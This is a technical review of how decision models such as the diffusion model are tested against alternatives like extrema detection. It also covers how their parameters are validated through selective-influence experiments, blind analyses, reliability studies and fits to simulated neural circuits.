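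Researchers who disagree about thresholds still assume that people add up evidence over time. Stine and colleagues questioned this assumption by comparing the diffusion model with two strategies that don't add up evidence. In extrema detection, a person examines one sample of evidence after another, forgets the weak ones, and responds to the first that is strong enough. In the snapshot strategy, a person relies on a single sample taken at a random moment. Under either strategy, the person guesses if the stimulus ends too soon.

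Researchers commonly look for three signs that people accumulate (or "integrate") evidence. One comes from tasks with a fixed stimulus duration. The experimenter adds a brief pulse of motion at a random moment and measures how much it affects the choice. If pulses affect choices equally whenever they occur, the person seems to have used the whole stimulus.

In simulations with 30,000 trials for each strategy, all three produced this pattern. The snapshot strategy does so because the sampled moment varies between trials, so on average every moment counts equally. Extrema detection favours early evidence, because a person who has already responded ignores the rest, but it does so only slightly when strong samples are rare. If a trial has ten samples and each has a 2% chance of triggering a response, the last sample is 83% as likely as the first to decide the trial. With a 20% chance, it is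 only 13% as likely. At 2%, about four trials in five end in a guess, which adds enough noise to hide the slight preference for early evidence.

A second sign that people average out noise is that they become more accurate when they see the stimulus for longer, but extrema detection also predicts this improvement, only because the person guesses less often. If each sample has a 2% chance of being extreme enough to decide the choice, the evidence decides 18% of trials after 10 samples, 33% after 20 and 55% after 40. When Stine and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to 20,000 trials simulated from extrema detection, the fitted curve passed close to the simulated data.

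The true model, extrema detection, still had a better BIC, by 70, so a researcher who had included it in the comparison would have identified it. But this depended on specifying the details of extrema detection correctly. In one version of the model, a person who has seen no strong sample chooses based on the last sample instead of guessing. This version had a worse BIC than the diffusion model on the same data, by about 9. A researcher who compared only those two models would have wrongly concluded that the simulated person added up evidence.

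The third sign comes from tasks in which people respond when ready. They take longer when the stimulus is weak, which rules out the simple snapshot strategy, because the timing of a snapshot doesn't depend on the stimulus. Extrema detection predicts the slowing, since strong samples take longer to turn up when the stimulus is weak. Its decision times follow an exponential distribution, in which the shortest times are the most common, unlike in real response times. But adding a normally distributed non-decision time produces the steep left side and long right tail seen in real data.

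Stine and colleagues ran a model-recovery study on this last kind of task, with 200 simulated data sets of each size.

| Trials in each data set | Data sets with no strong support for either model |
|---|---|
| 120 | 181 of 200 |
| 1,200 | 63 of 200 |
| 12,000 | at most 1 of 200 |

Assuming the wrong strategy also distorts the parameter estimates. Fitting the diffusion model to data from extrema detection underestimated both evidence quality and non-decision time. If patients relied on extrema detection more often than controls did, researchers could conclude that the patients had poorer evidence when the groups differed only in how they used it.

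### Designs that separate the strategies

Extrema detection ignores most of the evidence, so it needs much better evidence to reach the same accuracy. It also reaches decisions sooner, so its non-decision time must be longer, usually by 50 to 150 milliseconds, to give the same response times. Stine and colleagues designed an experiment in which neither the quality of the evidence nor the non-decision time could be freely adjusted.

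Six people judged the direction of moving dots. In some blocks they responded when ready, and in others the experimenter controlled how long they saw the dots. Because the dots were the same, each model had to use the same evidence quality in both. In separate trials, all the dots moved together, and participants responded as fast as they could without making mistakes. These decisions should take almost no time, so the response times gave a direct estimate of non-decision time, between 0.33 and 0.42 s.

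Evidence quality here means κ, which is multiplied by motion strength C to give the drift rate, with noise fixed at 1. If the boundaries are a distance B above and below the starting point, the EZ equations for accuracy and mean response time apply with v = κC and a = 2B.

For the first participant, fitting only the mean response times gave κ = 15.7 and B = 0.87. If we ignore a tiny bias, these values imply a decision time of 0.49 s and an accuracy of 94% at a motion strength of 10%. The fit had not used the participant's choices, so they could test the predicted accuracy.

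The fitted values of κ were four to seven times as high for extrema detection as for the diffusion model. Extrema detection fitted the mean response times worse for all six people and the full distributions far worse, by BIC differences of 464 to 1,495. With the same κ in both kinds of block, it fitted the controlled-duration trials visibly poorly for four people. It predicted two people's choices slightly better than the diffusion model, but it failed at least one test for each person.

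Rejecting extrema detection does not establish perfect accumulation. The diffusion model accounted convincingly for the data from three participants. For two more, Stine and colleagues found better fits with a leak that had a time constant of 0.80 or 0.84 s. At 0.80 s, evidence from half a second ago keeps 54% of its weight. These time constants may be too short, because any decision time left in the speeded trials would inflate the estimate of non-decision time. No model accounted satisfactorily for the sixth participant's data. Ranking the models would still have put one of them first, so their absolute fit needs checking too.

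### Controlling each sample of evidence

In *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) replied that accumulation is easier to detect when the experimenter controls the evidence from moment to moment. In one of the experiments they reanalysed, two monkeys saw seven motion samples of 150 milliseconds each and reported the overall direction. One monkey completed 72,137 trials and the other 33,416. The strength of each sample was known, so each strategy's prediction could be calculated for every sequence.

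For both monkeys, the accumulation model had a far lower AIC than the extrema-detection and snapshot models and several variants of each. One monkey was more accurate than is possible using a single sample, which ruled out the basic snapshot strategy without any comparison of fits.

On some trials, the two strategies predict different choices. Suppose six samples each favour right by 1 unit and one favours left by 4. The total favours right by 2, but the strongest sample favours left. A subject who adds up the evidence should usually choose right, while one who waits for an extreme sample should tend to choose left. The two monkeys completed 1,865 and 1,831 such trials, and both followed the total more often than the strongest sample. Hyafil and colleagues also report that accumulation best explained the choices of rats and humans in other tasks, and that early and late evidence combined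 to determine choices.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit to average accuracy, because it depends on how people and animals respond to particular sequences. But the accumulation model could give each of the seven samples any weight, so it matched the monkeys' changing sensitivity over the trial almost by design, as Hyafil and colleagues acknowledge. It also had no response threshold. The results therefore support the broad claim that subjects add up evidence, but they don't show that the total grows without loss or stops at a fixed level. They also come from tasks in which the experimenter decides when the stimulus ends, and someone free to answer at any time may make less effort to use all the evidence.

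The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Stine and colleagues also rejected extrema detection in every participant, using a design that could test for it. Their warning was about earlier experiments whose designs could not rule it in or out.

### Is fitted decision noise really noise?

Comparing models can also test a parameter that captures whatever the rest of the model fails to predict, as decision noise does in many models of choice. Decision noise is 1/β, where β is the inverse temperature, so a higher value means more random choice. If people follow a rule that the model lacks, their fitted noise will also rise.

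Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for such rules in data from 1,392 people who did the Horizon Task. Participants choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and participants then make either one free choice or six. When they have six, trying the less promising machine can inform their later choices, and their first free choice is more variable than when they have only one. In the standard model, this added variability is represented as higher decision noise.

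Neural networks can learn far more complicated rules than the standard logistic model can. If such rules explained the extra variability, networks should predict the six-choice games better than the logistic model does and close the gap in accuracy with the one-choice games. The table gives the proportion of first free choices that each type of model predicted correctly in games not used for training, averaged over several kinds of network.

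| Analysis | Logistic model, one choice | Logistic model, six choices | Networks, one choice | Networks, six choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pooled | 0.807 | 0.732 | 0.811 | 0.731 |
| Individuals distinguished | 0.799 | 0.737 | 0.819 | 0.759 |
| First game only | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.828 | 0.753 |

With the player's identity as an input, the networks were about two percentage points more accurate than the logistic model in both longer and shorter games, so the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of game stayed at about six points. The networks had captured real structure that the logistic model missed, but that structure was not specific to the longer games. Carrying information over from earlier games did not remove the gap either.

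In the first-game analysis, the networks predicted both kinds of game worse than the logistic model did. They lost more accuracy on the one-choice games, which shrank the gap from 11.3 points to 7.5. These accuracies do not support Luo and colleagues' suggestion that the smaller gap reflects structure that the networks recovered. The test set was also small, about 140 games if it held a tenth of the first games.

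The results make it less likely that the extra noise is an artefact of an overly simple model, but they cannot show that the choices are random. Luo and colleagues point out that they had no measurements of gaze, fidgeting, attention or boredom, so the networks could not use this information. If a wandering gaze determined some of the choices, no model in the study could distinguish those choices from random ones. The safer conclusion is that six-choice games are less predictable from the recorded choices and rewards, not that people add noise in order to explore.

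### Searching for models automatically

Researchers who write models by hand usually compare a few. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that search through far more. In one, GeCCo, a large language model writes cognitive models as short Python programs, receives a score for how well each predicts behaviour, and revises them. Such a search could find a strategy, such as extrema detection, that a researcher had not considered.

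Automated search also makes mimicry more likely. Jagadish and colleagues warn that it can produce distinct programs that are behaviourally indistinguishable. One run might produce a collapsing threshold and another the equivalent urgency signal. No score based on choices and response times can separate the two. Which one the search returns may depend on what appeared most often in the language model's training data.

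When two programs differ only slightly in their predictions, a new experiment can test the conditions in which they disagree most, and the search itself could generate that experiment. Jagadish and colleagues caution that such experiments tend to test odd cases that separate the programs but reveal little about the mind. For programs with identical predictions, they suggest requiring each one to predict neural recordings as well as choices, since programs that produce the same behaviour can differ in the intermediate quantities they compute.

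## Testing parameters with experimental manipulations

Researchers can also test what a parameter measures by changing the task and seeing which parameters change. Harder stimuli should lower the drift rate, instructions to be careful should raise the threshold, a reward for one answer should move the starting point, and an awkward way of responding should lengthen non-decision time. In this test of selective influence, the intended parameter has to change (convergent validity) and the others have to stay the same (discriminant validity).

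The test works only if the fit lets every parameter differ between conditions. If a researcher holds the threshold constant across levels of difficulty, the fit cannot show whether difficulty changes it. Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, point out that many studies assume selective influence and get very good fits, while the results that conflict with it come from studies that let the parameters vary.

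### Judging orange and blue squares

*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) counts a 2004 experiment by Voss, Rothermund and Voss among the earliest systematic tests. Participants saw squares made of orange and blue pixels and reported which colour covered more. In the standard condition, the split was 53 to 47. In the second, it was 51.5 to 48.5. The third doubled the time limit to 3 seconds and asked participants to work carefully. The fourth made them use one finger for both response keys, starting from a key in between. The table gives the average estimates for 36 students, with s set to 1.

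| Parameter | Standard | Harder stimuli | Accuracy stressed | One finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Drift rate towards orange, orange squares | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Drift rate towards blue, blue squares | 1.03 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Starting point, as a fraction of the threshold | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Non-decision time | 0.47 s | 0.47 s | 0.52 s | 0.73 s |

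Each manipulation changed the parameter it was meant to change. Harder stimuli roughly halved the drift rate and affected no other parameter. But stressing accuracy also lengthened non-decision time by 0.05 s. Voss, Rothermund and Voss thought this plausible, since people may press a key more slowly when they have more time. Responding with one finger also moved the starting point and raised the drift rate for blue squares, and the researchers had no easy explanation for either effect.

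A second experiment, with 24 students, favoured one colour in the scoring. A correct answer of that colour earned 10 points instead of 5, and a wrong one lost 5 instead of 10. The starting point was 0.54 when orange was favoured and 0.44 when blue was. No other parameter differed significantly, but with a dozen people in each group, that is weak evidence that nothing else changed. The model can represent a preference for one response through either the starting point or the drift rate, and the drift rates for all four kinds of stimulus were also shifted towards the favoured colour, by 0.01 to 0.42.

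Both experiments gave the model little data. Each fit in the first experiment used 40 trials, well below the 150 or so recommended in later recovery studies. Averaging over people partly makes up for this when the effect is large, but small side effects could easily go unnoticed.

### What else changes when people hurry

Most of the problems have come from speed instructions, which are meant to change only threshold but can change other parameters too. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* cites the colour experiment, in which the instructions affected threshold and non-decision time; a recognition-memory experiment by Starns and colleagues, in which they also affected drift rate; and work by Rae and colleagues, in which stressing speed lowered drift rate. *Are you confident enough to act?* compared eight models, one for each combination of the three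 parameters that the instruction might change. The best model let threshold and non-decision time differ between speed and accuracy conditions and kept a single drift rate. However, Dutilh and colleagues cite a brightness task in which Ratcliff found that drift rate, starting point and threshold each changed only with the manipulation meant to affect it.

A lower drift rate is the most puzzling of these side effects, because the stimulus is the same whether or not people hurry. It can also be small enough to miss. When the first participant's threshold falls from 0.14 to 0.10, accuracy falls from 80% to 73% and the mean response time falls to 0.531 s. If the drift rate also falls, from 0.10 to 0.08, accuracy is 69% and the mean response time is 0.538 s. The lower drift rate therefore adds only 7 milliseconds to the mean response time and lowers accuracy by four percentage points, which is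 about two standard errors with 500 trials. If the participant guessed at random on 18% of the hurried trials, accuracy would fall by the same four points, so a fitted fall in drift rate may partly reflect guesses that the model does not include.

A side effect may occur because the estimates of drift rate or non-decision time reflect part of a real change in caution, or because the instruction changes several processes. People told to be accurate may try harder, which would raise the quality of the evidence they extract, and may double-check the key before pressing it, which would add to non-decision time. The experiment tests at once whether the parameter measures only caution and whether the instruction changes only caution, so a side effect alone cannot show which assumption is wrong.

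Fitting the same data with more than one method can help show whether a manipulation's apparent side effects come from the method. In a recognition-memory study by Arnold, Bröder and Bayen, a manipulation of caution changed the estimates of threshold, drift rate and non-decision time in the full diffusion model, but only the threshold estimate with the EZ formulas. Both analyses used the same data, so at least one gave an incorrect result for drift rate and non-decision time. The EZ result isn't necessarily the correct one, because an insensitive method can miss real changes in those parameters.

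Independent evidence about the suspected process is better. If careful people move more slowly, a direct measure of when the movement begins should show it. Dutilh and colleagues cite Rinkenauer and colleagues' electrical recordings of hand preparation, which suggest that speed instructions affect processes outside the decision.

### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

A researcher who knows what an experiment was meant to change can unintentionally choose an analysis that shows that change. Dutilh and colleagues guarded against this by giving data to experts who did not know what the experimenters had manipulated.

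Twenty psychology students in Basel judged the direction of moving dots for just under two hours. After 400 practice trials, each completed 18 blocks of 156 trials. Easy trials, with 20% of the dots moving together, were mixed with hard ones at 10%, so participants could not adjust their caution to the difficulty in advance. In some blocks participants got a message when they took longer than 0.8 s, and in others when they made an error. In some blocks one direction was twice as common as the other, and participants were told this in the instructions.

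Dutilh and colleagues then built 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions, A and B. Ease, caution and bias could each be higher in A, higher in B or the same in both, which makes 27 patterns. Only 14 are distinct, because the 26 patterns with a difference form 13 pairs that become identical when the labels A and B are swapped. To hide the design, the researchers shuffled the order of the data sets and the participant numbers, and relabelled some of the left and right responses.

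Seventeen teams took part. For every data set, each team inferred whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time differed and in which direction, giving 56 answers in all. The experimenters had not deliberately changed non-decision time in any data set. Five teams used a simple diffusion model without between-trial variability, five used the full diffusion model and five used the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA). The other two fitted no model and relied on summary statistics and their long experience with such models.

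On average, 71% of the answers were correct, but answering "no difference" every time would have scored 52%. The best team scored 84%, with four missed effects and five false alarms. It used EZ2, an extension of the EZ method that also estimates the starting point.

### Where the errors came from

Some errors depended on the model. When caution differed, the diffusion teams tended to report that non-decision time differed as well, while the LBA teams tended to report a difference in ease. The LBA teams' errors are consistent with the trade-off between the model's threshold and overall drift rate seen in comparisons of the two models. Leaving out the questions about non-decision time raises the average to 84% for the simple diffusion model and 82% for the full one, with one team using the full model reaching 93%, but lowers the LBA teams' average to 59%. However, Dutilh and colleagues chose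 this analysis after seeing the results, and it removes the questions on which the diffusion model did worst.

The analysts' decisions mattered too. No two teams used the same procedure, and scores among the five that fitted the simple diffusion model ranged from 66% to 84%. Two of the LBA teams assumed that each data set contained a single manipulation unless the evidence for more was extremely strong, but ten of the 14 contained two or three. Those two teams missed effects on about 30% of their answers, raised false alarms on only 5%, and disagreed with each other on one of 56 answers. Dutilh and colleagues found no clear advantage for any way of estimating parameters or testing for differences, but they could not fully separate these choices from the choice of model because every team used its own combination.

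EZ2 probably succeeded because it uses the mean and variance of all the response times. Other methods rely more on the fastest responses, which are few and vary more by chance, so those methods may be more likely to show a difference in non-decision time. Overall, the simpler methods did as well as the complicated ones, but every data set had only two conditions, and complex models may benefit more from designs with more conditions.

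The teams were probably right in the remaining cases counted as errors. In three data sets, most teams reported no bias, although the experimenters had tried to create one. The biased condition in those comparisons came from blocks that stressed accuracy, and participants' choices in those blocks showed no sign of bias, so the manipulation seems to have failed.

The scoring also assumed that speed instructions change only caution. Dutilh and colleagues therefore rescored the answers under two other assumptions, both based on earlier studies and on emails that teams sent before submitting. The table shows the average score for each type of model.

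| Assumed effect of speed instructions | Simple diffusion | Full diffusion | LBA | No fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 74% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Caution and ease | 78% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| Caution and non-decision time | 83% | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The second row leaves out three data sets in which ease and caution changed in opposite directions, because their correct answers became unclear. Dutilh and colleagues report that the average rose to 85% under this scoring, but the scores they list for individual teams average about 78%. They suggest that this set of assumptions may be closest to the truth, since every type of model does well under it.

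That is a reasonable guess, but rescoring can't confirm it, because each new scoring favours one type of model by counting its most common false alarm as a correct answer. The diffusion teams' scores improve when a change in non-decision time counts as correct, and the LBA teams' scores improve when a change in ease does. The exercise does show that the two types of model imply different explanations of what happens when people hurry, and that knowing the instructions is not enough to tell which explanation is true.

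The 17 teams had no hypothesis, which made their task harder in one way than ordinary research. A researcher who knows that the stimuli got harder would rarely conclude that they got easier. But researchers often compare older with younger adults, or patients with controls, without knowing what differs between them, which puts them in much the same position as the teams.

### Evidence that builds up gradually

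Smith and Lilburn proposed a different explanation for the false alarms about non-decision time. Standard models assume that evidence is at full strength as soon as accumulation begins, but in a random-dot display the visual system has to combine the movements of many dots to determine their overall direction. In one study of three observers, motion judgements improved with viewing time for about 0.45 s and then levelled off, whereas the comparable period for detecting a spot of light is 0.1 s or less.

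A slow build-up could distort the estimates, as a simplified case without noise shows. In this case, the input rises in a straight line to full strength over 0.4 s and then stays constant. A careful person needs as much evidence as a full-strength input would supply in 0.20 s. Because the input starts slowly, the decision takes 0.40 s, a delay of 0.20 s. A hurried person needs only as much evidence as a full-strength input would supply in 0.05 s and decides after 0.20 s, a delay of 0.15 s. A model in which the input starts at full strength can account for these delays only as non-decision time. Fitting it would therefore suggest that hurrying had shortened non-decision time by 0.05 s, when only the threshold had changed.

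Smith and Lilburn fitted all the data from the Basel experiment with a model of this kind:

dX = vθ(t) dt + √(s²θ(t) + c²) dW

The function θ(t) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c is a source of noise that is present from the start. Early in a trial, the drift is close to zero but the constant noise is not, so some trials reach the wrong boundary almost at once. The model therefore produces fast errors without variability in the starting point. It also didn't need variability in non-decision time, which left it with as many free parameters as the standard model. According to Smith and Lilburn, it fitted better overall and gave more meaningful estimates.

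They did not fit the models blind, and they constrained them by assuming selective influence for some parameters. So although the reanalysis shows that a gradual build-up can account for the data with fewer side effects, it is a weaker test of whether the side effects exist. The evidence for the build-up is also open to dispute. Motion judgements might improve with viewing time because people are accumulating evidence for the decision, and some laboratories have measured improvement lasting up to a second. Smith and Lilburn's best argument for a perceptual limit is that the build-up was nearly the same across observers and motion strengths, whereas people can choose how long to accumulate evidence.

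Random dots may also be an unusual stimulus, and hurrying appeared to change non-decision time in the colour and memory experiments too. When Smith later refitted data from a task about numbers of items, the standard model fitted substantially better if non-decision time could vary with the instructions. Either the gradual build-up is common to all these tasks, or the instructions have some real effect outside the decision.

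### The same people in different tasks

Researchers often treat a parameter as a property of a person, for example by calling someone with a high threshold cautious. This requires the estimate to be stable over time. Lerche and Voss (2016), in *Retest reliability of the parameters of the Ratcliff diffusion model*, gave 105 people a word-recognition task and a memory task, gave another 128 people a priming task, and later retested both groups. The correlations between the two sessions were above 0.70 for drift rate and threshold in all three tasks, so people who had high estimates in the first session tended to have high estimates in the second, at least when they repeated the same task.

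Moving to a different task is a more demanding test. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session, and fitted a reinforcement-learning model to each task. Decision noise generalised to some extent. It changed with age in similar ways across tasks, and a person's value in one task helped to predict their value in another, though less well than the method would have allowed. There was no evidence that learning rates or forgetting generalised, and in some cases they changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks.

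A learning rate might differ between tasks because people adapt to them. Suppose an option pays 1 point on 80% of trials and nothing on the rest. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimated value stays near 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With a learning rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.23, so the person often undervalues a good option after a few unrewarded trials. But if the chance of a reward suddenly drops to 20% and the person keeps choosing the option, the average estimate takes about seven trials to fall below 0.5 at the lower rate and only two at the higher rate. A low learning rate is better when the chances of reward stay the same, and a high one is better when they keep changing. A 20-year-old who learns more slowly than a child in one task and faster in another may be better at adjusting to both.

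Eckstein and colleagues also found that no parameter reliably captured one distinct process across the tasks. The same parameter can represent different processes even when the equations match. If a task has only a few pictures, each with one correct button, people can remember the right answer after seeing it once. The model has no such memory, so it needs a learning rate close to 1 to reproduce the behaviour. In a task with dozens of pictures, the same person may have to learn gradually, and the fitted learning rate will then measure that gradual learning instead. Reporting that a patient group has a low learning rate in general, rather than only in the task they did, would therefore require evidence from several tasks.

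### What a selective response supports

Testing for selective influence can reveal that a model is wrong when ordinary fits would not. For example, someone using extrema detection waits for one strong sample and ignores the rest. Suppose samples arrive every 10 milliseconds, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the person waits for a sample beyond 2.5 in either direction when careful, but only beyond 2 when hurried. Hurrying then lowers accuracy from 76% to 72% and the mean decision time from 0.71 s to 0.20 s. With s at 0.1, the EZ formulas correctly show the threshold falling, from 0.20 to 0.10, but they also show the drift rate rising from 0.057 to 0.093, even though the quality of the samples didn't change. In real experiments, hurrying usually leaves the drift rate unchanged or lowers it, so people who hurry do not look much like this extrema detector.

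Even if harder stimuli lower only the drift rate, a low drift rate may have causes other than difficulty. This matters when a researcher finds a low drift rate in patients and tries to infer its cause. The patients might have been rushing, since hurrying can lower the drift rate in some tasks. Their thresholds would then probably be lower too, which the researcher can check.

If a manipulation changes only the intended parameter, and does so across several tasks and fitting methods, it is reasonable to use that parameter as a measure of the manipulated factor. A threshold that passes this test can measure how speed instructions change the amount of evidence people require, but it does not identify the process behind the change. An instruction that made the brain multiply the accumulated evidence by 1.4 would have the same effect on behaviour as one that lowered the threshold from 0.14 to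 0.10, just as an urgency signal can mimic a collapsing threshold. In either case, the fitted threshold would be the only parameter to change.

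## Fitting behavioural models to simulated neural circuits

A researcher can make a known change to a simulated neural circuit, such as lowering the threshold or amplifying the evidence, then fit the diffusion model to the circuit's choices and response times to see which fitted parameters respond. With a living participant, the researcher cannot directly check which of these changes an instruction produced.

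This is cross-fitting, as in the comparisons of the diffusion model with the linear ballistic accumulator, except that the model generating the data now consists of neurons and synapses. The test has five steps:

1. Build a circuit that makes two-choice decisions.
2. Change one of its parameters and leave the rest alone.
3. Run each version for many trials at several levels of difficulty, recording choices and response times.
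4. Fit the diffusion model to each version's behaviour, as if it came from a person.
5. Note which fitted parameters changed, then repeat from step 2 with another circuit parameter.

In *Reward-driven changes in striatal pathway competition shape evidence evaluation in decision-making*, Dunovan, Vich and colleagues (2019) call this "upwards mapping", a term they take from Michael Frank. They contrast it with the older practice of starting from an algorithm and assigning its steps to plausible parts of the brain.

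### A network of 2,000 neurons

Much of this work uses a network that Xiao-Jing Wang published in 2002. As Lam, Borduqui and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Effects of Altered Excitation-Inhibition Balance on Decision Making in a Cortical Circuit Model*, the network has 1,600 excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of the neurons they connect to, and 400 inhibitory neurons, which lower it. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks towards a resting level while incoming spikes push it up or down. When the voltage reaches a limit, the neuron fires a spike and resets.

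Two groups of excitatory neurons, with 240 neurons each, represent the two answers, one group per answer. Connections within a group have 1.7 times the normal strength, so activity in a group tends to sustain itself. Connections from one group to the other excitatory neurons have about 0.88 times the normal strength. The remaining 1,120 excitatory neurons favour neither answer.

Each group receives the stimulus as random spikes, averaging 40 per second when the dots have no common direction. If 12.8% of the dots move left, the left group receives about 45 per second and the right group about 35. Both groups excite the same pool of inhibitory neurons, which suppresses both. As one group becomes more active, it drives enough inhibition to silence the other, and its own firing rises from about 1.5 to more than 30 spikes per second. The first group to reach 15 spikes per second determines the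 choice.

The network can accumulate evidence for a second or more, even though, as Zhang explains, its recurrent excitation passes through NMDA receptors, a type of synaptic receptor whose effects last less than about a tenth of a second. The activity lasts longer because the neurons in a group keep re-exciting one another. The documentation of Brian 2, a program for simulating spiking neurons, includes code for the network, so other researchers can alter it and rerun the test.

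### Diffusion fits to the spiking network

In *Relating a Spiking Neural Network Model and the Diffusion Model of Decision-Making*, Umakantha, Purcell and Palmeri (2022) ran the test on Wang's network. Each simulated experiment combined several levels of difficulty with several values of one circuit parameter. The network does not process moving dots, so difficulty was a number that set its input.

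They made the fitted drift rate rise in proportion to motion strength and kept the threshold the same at every difficulty. They compared both assumptions with more flexible versions, in which each difficulty had its own drift rate or its own threshold. To fit the response times, they counted how many fell into each of several time bins, which protects the fit from outliers. If the model allows no response before 0.30 s, a single response at 0.29 s among thousands has a probability of zero, and a fit to the individual times would rule out those parameter values.

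To see which parameters had changed, Umakantha and colleagues first let drift rate, threshold and non-decision time all differ between versions of the circuit. They then held one of the three constant and used the Bayesian information criterion to check whether the fit became significantly worse. The table gives the results.

| Change in the circuit | Fitted parameter that changed | Usual reading of the fit | What the change does |
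|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the input | Drift rate | Better or worse evidence | Alters the evidence reaching the network |
| Threshold | Threshold | More or less caution | Alters the activity needed for a response |
| Stimulus-processing time | Non-decision time | Faster or slower perception | Alters the delay before evidence arrives |
| Background input | Threshold | More or less caution | Alters input unrelated to the stimulus |
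| Strength of recurrent excitation | Threshold | More or less caution | Alters how strongly activity sustains itself |
| Receptor conductances | Threshold | More or less caution | Alters the effect of incoming spikes |

In the first three rows, each circuit parameter has an obvious counterpart in the diffusion model, and the fit recovered it. In the last three, the activity level that triggered a response stayed the same, but the fitted threshold changed. A researcher who saw only the behaviour would report a change in caution in four of the six cases, although the stopping rule had changed in only one of them.

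Whether "caution" is the wrong word in the other three depends on what caused the change. If telling people to hurry raises the background input to their decision circuit, the extra input may be how the brain implements lower caution. But Umakantha and colleagues point out that different circuit settings can also represent different people, who may vary in age, experience or disease. A patient with weaker receptors could have a different fitted threshold from a healthy person without having adopted a more or less cautious policy. Interpreting the threshold as caution is therefore safer when the same person responds to an instruction than when a study compares patients with controls.

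### Why self-excitation looks like a threshold

A simplified circuit shows how recurrent excitation can affect the fitted threshold. Suppose a group's activity r fades with a time constant τ, while each unit of activity feeds back w units of excitation:

dr/dt = (−r + wr + input) / τ

Both groups follow this equation. Shared inhibition subtracts the same amount from each, so it cancels in the difference between them. With noise added, that difference follows the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, which is the diffusion model with the extra term λX, where λ = (w − 1)/τ. If τ is 0.1 s, a feedback strength w of exactly 1 gives λ = 0 and perfect accumulation. A strength of 0.8 gives a leak of 2 per second, and a strength of 1.2 makes the difference grow by itself at a rate of 2 per second.

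In this example, the circuit has the first participant's values of v = 0.10, a = 0.14 and s = 0.10, and only the feedback changes. The last two columns show the drift rate and threshold that an ordinary diffusion model needs to match the circuit's accuracy and mean decision time, if non-decision time is known.

| Feedback strength w | λ | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Fitted drift rate | Fitted threshold |
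|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2 | 83.6% | 0.57 s | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 80.2% | 0.42 s | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 76.8% | 0.33 s | 0.099 | 0.121 |

The true threshold is 0.14 in every row. Stronger feedback pushes the total away from the middle, so an early lead grows quickly whether it came from evidence or from noise. Decisions become faster and less accurate, as they would with a lower threshold, and the fitted drift rate hardly changes. A fit that also estimated non-decision time could divide the change among the parameters slightly differently.

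The full spiking network behaves similarly. Lam and colleagues weakened the NMDA receptors on its inhibitory neurons by 3%, which raised the ratio of excitation to inhibition. Activity then reached the 15-spike threshold sooner, and choices became less accurate.

### The Ising Decision Maker

A second study, *The neural implausibility of the diffusion decision model doesn't matter for cognitive psychometrics* (Wang and Donkin, 2024), is more favourable to the diffusion model. It used a different circuit, the Ising Decision Maker, which Verdonck and Tuerlinckx introduced in 2014. The circuit has two pools of 1,000 neurons. Each pool excites itself and inhibits the other directly, without a shared inhibitory pool.

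The model tracks the proportion of active neurons in each of two pools, so its state is a point on a square. Each trial starts with a fifth of the neurons in each pool active. The point tends to move downhill on an energy surface, but noise perturbs its path. When the stimulus appears, the surface develops two valleys, with the deeper one at the correct answer. The model responds when the point enters one of two "detection boxes". A larger box extends closer to the starting point, so enlarging it has much the same effect as lowering a threshold.

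Wang and Donkin drew 100 random sets of parameter values and simulated 1,000 trials from each. In their first analysis, they varied stimulus distinctness, box size and non-decision time, and fitted the simple diffusion model. As stimulus distinctness rose from 0 to 1, the fitted drift rate rose linearly from 0 to 5, and the other two fitted parameters did not change. The fit recovered non-decision time almost exactly. Box size affected only the fitted threshold, but not proportionally. Tripling box size from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered the threshold from about 0.4 to 0.3. Most of that drop occurred among the larger boxes, so the fit could miss real differences in caution among people with small boxes.

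The result for non-decision time was almost guaranteed, because both models add it to the decision time as a constant. The results for drift rate and threshold are more informative, because the energy surface is very different from a diffusion between two fixed boundaries.

The parameters corresponded less neatly when Wang and Donkin fitted the Ising model to simulated diffusion data. When they raised the diffusion threshold, the fitted Ising model had both a smaller detection box and less noise. Holding the Ising model's noise constant made the fits much worse. This resembles the diffusion model's lack of a fixed unit of evidence, which means that only the threshold relative to the noise affects behaviour.

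### Parameters that one study varied and the other did not

In a second analysis, Wang and Donkin varied all six core parameters of the Ising model, including self-excitation and mutual inhibition, and this time fitted the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model. The table shows both of their analyses alongside the results from the spiking network.

| Circuit property | Spiking network, diffusion fit | Ising model, diffusion fit | Ising model, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck fit |
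|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus strength or sensitivity | Drift rate | Drift rate | Drift rate |
| Activity needed for a response | Threshold | Threshold, non-linearly | Threshold, mostly linearly |
| Time outside the decision | Non-decision time | Non-decision time | Non-decision time |
| Background input | Threshold | Not varied | Not varied |
| Recurrent or self-excitation | Threshold | Not varied | λ, when λ is positive |
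| Mutual inhibition | Not varied on its own (it acts through the shared pool) | Not varied | No parameter |

The two studies largely agree where they made comparable changes and fitted the same model. In the spiking network, the misleading threshold changes came from altering background input, recurrent excitation and receptor conductances. Wang and Donkin held the corresponding properties of the Ising model constant whenever they fitted the diffusion model, so their analysis could not have revealed the same problem. It supports using the diffusion model to compare conditions that differ only in difficulty, caution or non-decision time, but does not show that the model is reliable for comparing people whose circuits may differ in other ways.

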